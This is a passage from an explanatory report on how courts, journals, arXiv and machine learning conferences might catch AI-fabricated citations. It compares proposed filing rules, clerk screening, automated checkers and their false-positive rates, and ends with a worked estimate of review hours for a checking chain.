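The same National Law Review article proposes a "Hyperlink Rule" that would require each legal citation in an electronic filing to have a working link to an official site or a reputable legal database. The article argues that a lawyer who tries to link an invented case will discover that it isn't there.

That should work for a lawyer who adds the links by hand and looks at each page. It works less well if software adds them, because the link may lead to a real case with a different name, as with Feldman's *Himmelstein*.

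The proposed rule exempts people without lawyers unless the judge orders otherwise. This helps the many who can't afford a legal database, but it would also exempt the group that accounts for about 60% of the US decisions in Charlotin's list.

*Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. Attorneys would file a copy of every case they cite, and the court's filing system would reject any brief with a citation that had no matching copy. An invented case could still pass if a lawyer filed a fabricated copy, as happened in *Mata*, though the article claims it never could because it has no text. To catch fabricated copies, the system would have to compare each one with a copy from the court that decided the case. If it could fetch the court's copy, it would have little need for the lawyer's.

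Filing copies would still catch accidental fabrications, for the same reason that adding links would. The main objection is the burden on filers and courts. The article's answer is that lawyers can save each case as they read it, which is fair for lawyers with a subscription. Other filers may have to pay for access. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 per query.

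No US court seems to require a hash, a signed copy or anything else designed to let a program verify a citation. The closest requirement is in a 2020 order for New York's Commercial Division, which hears business disputes. The order requires parties to link to documents in the court's filing system and lets judges require links to cases and statutes. Programs can already partly check an ordinary volume-and-page citation, which is why the Free Law Project's lookup service works.

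### Screening by clerks

A court could instead run every filing through a checker itself. Princeton CITP suggests doing this at or before filing, and points to a project in which Stanford and Los Angeles County use AI to screen default judgments for defects. Thomson Reuters' *Can court clerks keep the human element central while using AI* already advertises CoCounsel, the assistant from the *Farris* case, to clerks as a way to find mismatched or nonexistent citations.

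Clerks would have to choose between missing more errors and checking more false alarms. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, caught 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. A busy clerk might reasonably prefer Claude Code, even though it missed more than a third of the errors.

Long briefs are also a problem. The test used short excerpts with a median of two case citations, and GPT-5 still ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of them. The longest brief the researchers collected had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

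Screening requires no extra work from people who file without a lawyer, but its mistakes may hurt them most. The test included 132 genuine citations that the free database CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as fake and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A lawyer can answer a flag by printing the case from Westlaw, but a person without a lawyer who found the case mentioned in another opinion may have no affordable way to prove it exists.

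Canada has less of this problem because CanLII, a free database, covers courts in every Canadian jurisdiction. One Ontario tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But according to Princeton CITP, CanLII doesn't let AI agents search it. Free, complete access to opinions with their official page numbers would probably help US filers more than any of the rules above, and it would also make automated checkers more accurate.

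### How much review already stops

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that moderators at the preprint server arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in such manuscripts were invented, more than four times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators weren't checking reference lists, so they probably rejected these papers for other faults. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of invented references pass moderation.

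They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and found that 85.3% of those references were still there. This is a rough measure of how often journals catch invented references. The sample leaves out papers that no journal accepted, which makes review look weaker than it is. Some unmatched references are also real works that the program failed to find, and no reviewer would have removed those. These two problems probably don't fully explain a figure as high as 85%.

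Computer science conferences let invented references through as well. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked accepted papers at four of them. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably invented, counting references with badly wrong author lists. Some award-winning papers had them too. Scanning one venue cost about $0.04 per paper, so the computing cost is no reason to skip the check.

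### What conferences and arXiv do now

ICLR, a large machine learning conference, ran an automated checker on submissions for its 2026 meeting. According to ICLR (2026), the checker extracted the references and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. It had a "significant false positive rate" and would, for example, flag a real reference if the authors had translated its title into English. The area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, reviewed the flags first, and then the programme chairs checked all of them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference and let authors appeal.

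ICLR hasn't published its checker's false positive rate or the number of papers it rejected for fake references. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without full review, but that total includes rejections for other violations. Checking the flags by hand must have taken considerable work. If each submission had 50 references and the checker had matched the 3.7% false positive rate of the best checker in HALLMARK, it would have raised about 36,000 false flags.

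GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, reported finding fake references in 50 of the 300 submissions it scanned. At that rate, the whole conference would have had more than 3,000 such papers. GPTZero predicted only hundreds, so the 300 were probably not a random sample.

ACL, the main conference on language processing, checked much later. Reviewers had already spotted many fake references, and those papers were rejected during review. While preparing the final versions of accepted papers, the organisers found more than 100 others that cited nonexistent work. According to the ACL statement, they used an automated system at that stage because the papers no longer had to be anonymous, and experts confirmed every flag. The authors lost their places, some after making travel plans, and have to resubmit through the normal process. Running the check at submission would also have saved the reviewers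 time.

arXiv suspends authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they posted unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints. Tay notes that the policy became public in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page, and reports that suspended authors must afterwards get every paper through peer review before posting it. Sigurðsson described something milder: arXiv asks for this in some cases and typically drops the condition after three papers.

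Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) like the policy but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson similarly says that there are plenty of tools, but that testing and deploying one takes a lot of work and the tool soon goes out of date.

The large publishers generally hold authors responsible for whatever AI wrote and ask them to disclose its use. This is the journal equivalent of certification and has the same weakness. *Testing Our Foundations* recommends targeted checks of high-risk cases, since reviewers can't audit every reference by hand. In one part of that study, the most common problem was a mismatch between the publisher's data for a reference and the reference printed in the paper, so a publisher that checked only the data could blame authors for errors they hadn't made.

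### Glynn's proposal: deposit every source

Glynn, a librarian at the University of Louisville, wants journals to demand the full text of every cited source with the manuscript. One of his examples is a 2024 *PLoS One* article on blended learning. A reference in it contained the words "Regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT, and the editors couldn't identify 18 of the 76 references. They retracted the article 45 days after publishing it. Under Glynn's rule, the authors would have had to produce those 18 works before anyone reviewed the paper.

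Sharing the files could infringe copyright. Glynn answers that only editors and reviewers would see them, and that US law may allow this as fair use. In 2013 a federal court in Texas accepted a fair use defence from a law firm that had copied scientific articles for patent filings, partly because the copies served as evidence that the articles existed. Other countries have narrower copyright exceptions, so Glynn would let authors leave out a source's file if they explain why. Editors would then investigate only those sources. He also suggests requiring a permanent identifier or catalogue link for every reference.

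The second objection is the extra work. Glynn thinks it would be small because responsible authors already have the full text of what they cite, and for a book they would send only the relevant chapter. That is optimistic if 80% of authors haven't read the full text of the papers they cite, as one estimate mentioned earlier suggests. For those authors the rule would be a burden, though arguably a deserved one. Somebody also has to compare the files with the references. At 50 references per paper, ICLR would have received nearly a million files, so a program would have to do most of the comparison.

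Glynn accepted in March 2025 that a determined author could forge whole articles, but argued that this was too much trouble for people who use AI to save effort. But a model can now write a passable fake article in minutes, and the unfinished paper on ResearchGate suggests that somebody has already tried something similar. The proposal works much better against fake references included by accident, which are probably the majority. It would also give editors the text they need to check quotations and whether sources support the claims citing them, including paywalled text, which no lookup service can supply.

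### A thousand citations through the whole chain

To see how the checking work is divided, suppose that a court or journal receives 1,000 citations, of which 20 are fabricated, 20 have invented quotations, 30 are distorted and 930 are sound. Suppose also that 200 of the sound citations include a quotation and that none of the distorted ones do. These figures are all assumptions.

The existence check uses the rates of the best checker Kim and colleagues tested, which caught 99.0% of bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of good ones. The quotation check uses the 95.2% detection rate that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5. It assumes a 5% false positive rate because an exact search missed about 5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's genuine excerpts in the test by Kartáč and colleagues.

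The support check has two versions. The strict version catches 86% of distorted citations and wrongly flags 18% of sound ones. Both figures are the low ends of the ranges in Leung and colleagues' test. The cautious version catches 52% and wrongly flags 5%, the same rates Claude Opus 4.6 had with wrong pages in Verma's study.

The final assumption is that a person settles an existence or quotation flag in 5 minutes and a support flag in 15, and always gets it right. Nobody seems to have measured these times.

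| Check | Bad citations caught | Missed | False flags | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 20 of 20 | 0 | 36 | 5 |
| Quotation | 19 of 20 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Support, strict | 26 of 30 | 4 | 167 | 48 |
| Support, cautious | 16 of 30 | 14 | 47 | 16 |

With the strict support check, the chain catches 65 of the 70 bad citations and raises 213 false flags, and the review takes about 55 hours. With the cautious check, it catches 55 and raises 93 false flags, and the review takes about 23 hours. Reading the source behind every citation, at 15 minutes each, would take 250 hours. At the 1.2 cents per citation mentioned earlier, the computing for the support check would cost only about $12.

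These rates come from different fields and mostly from planted errors, so real results would probably be worse. For instance, the existence checker would raise 185 false flags instead of 36 at its 18.9% false positive rate for biomedical references, adding 12 hours of work.

Now suppose that, with better models, only 1 of the 1,000 citations is fabricated and 949 are sound. Everything else stays the same.

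| | Original mix | Almost no fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 70 | 51 |
| Caught, strict / cautious | 65 / 55 | 46 / 36 |
| Missed, strict / cautious | 5 / 15 | 5 / 15 |
| False flags, strict / cautious | 213 / 93 | 218 / 94 |
| Hours of review, strict / cautious | 55 / 23 | 55 / 21 |

The new mix has 19 fewer bad citations, but the review takes almost as long because reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms. The existence check loses the most efficiency. Reviewers spend 14 minutes on it for each fabricated citation they find in the original mix, but about three hours going through 38 flags to find one in the new mix. A conference that checks only whether references exist would catch 20 of the 70 bad citations in the original mix and 1 of the 51 in the new one.

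A reviewer who can't get through all the flags could start with those that matter most. Kartáč and colleagues do this for veterinary advice. A model scores each claim from 1, for no clinical consequence, to 5, for direct harm to a patient. Their formula gives one unsupported claim at level 5 about as much weight as fifty at level 1. A court could start with the authorities that a motion depends on, and check the extra cases cited for a settled point of law last.

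If the 1,000 citations came from 25 briefs and each filer checked their own, the strict chain would take each filer about two hours, and probably less, since a lawyer who has read the case can settle a flag quickly. If the court checked them all, a clerk would spend more than a week, mostly clearing citations that were fine. Filers could reasonably run the whole chain, while the court repeated only the existence and quotation checks, which take about seven hours, and added a support check on the few authorities that decide the outcome. People without lawyers would need a free tool and free access to the opinions to do their share.
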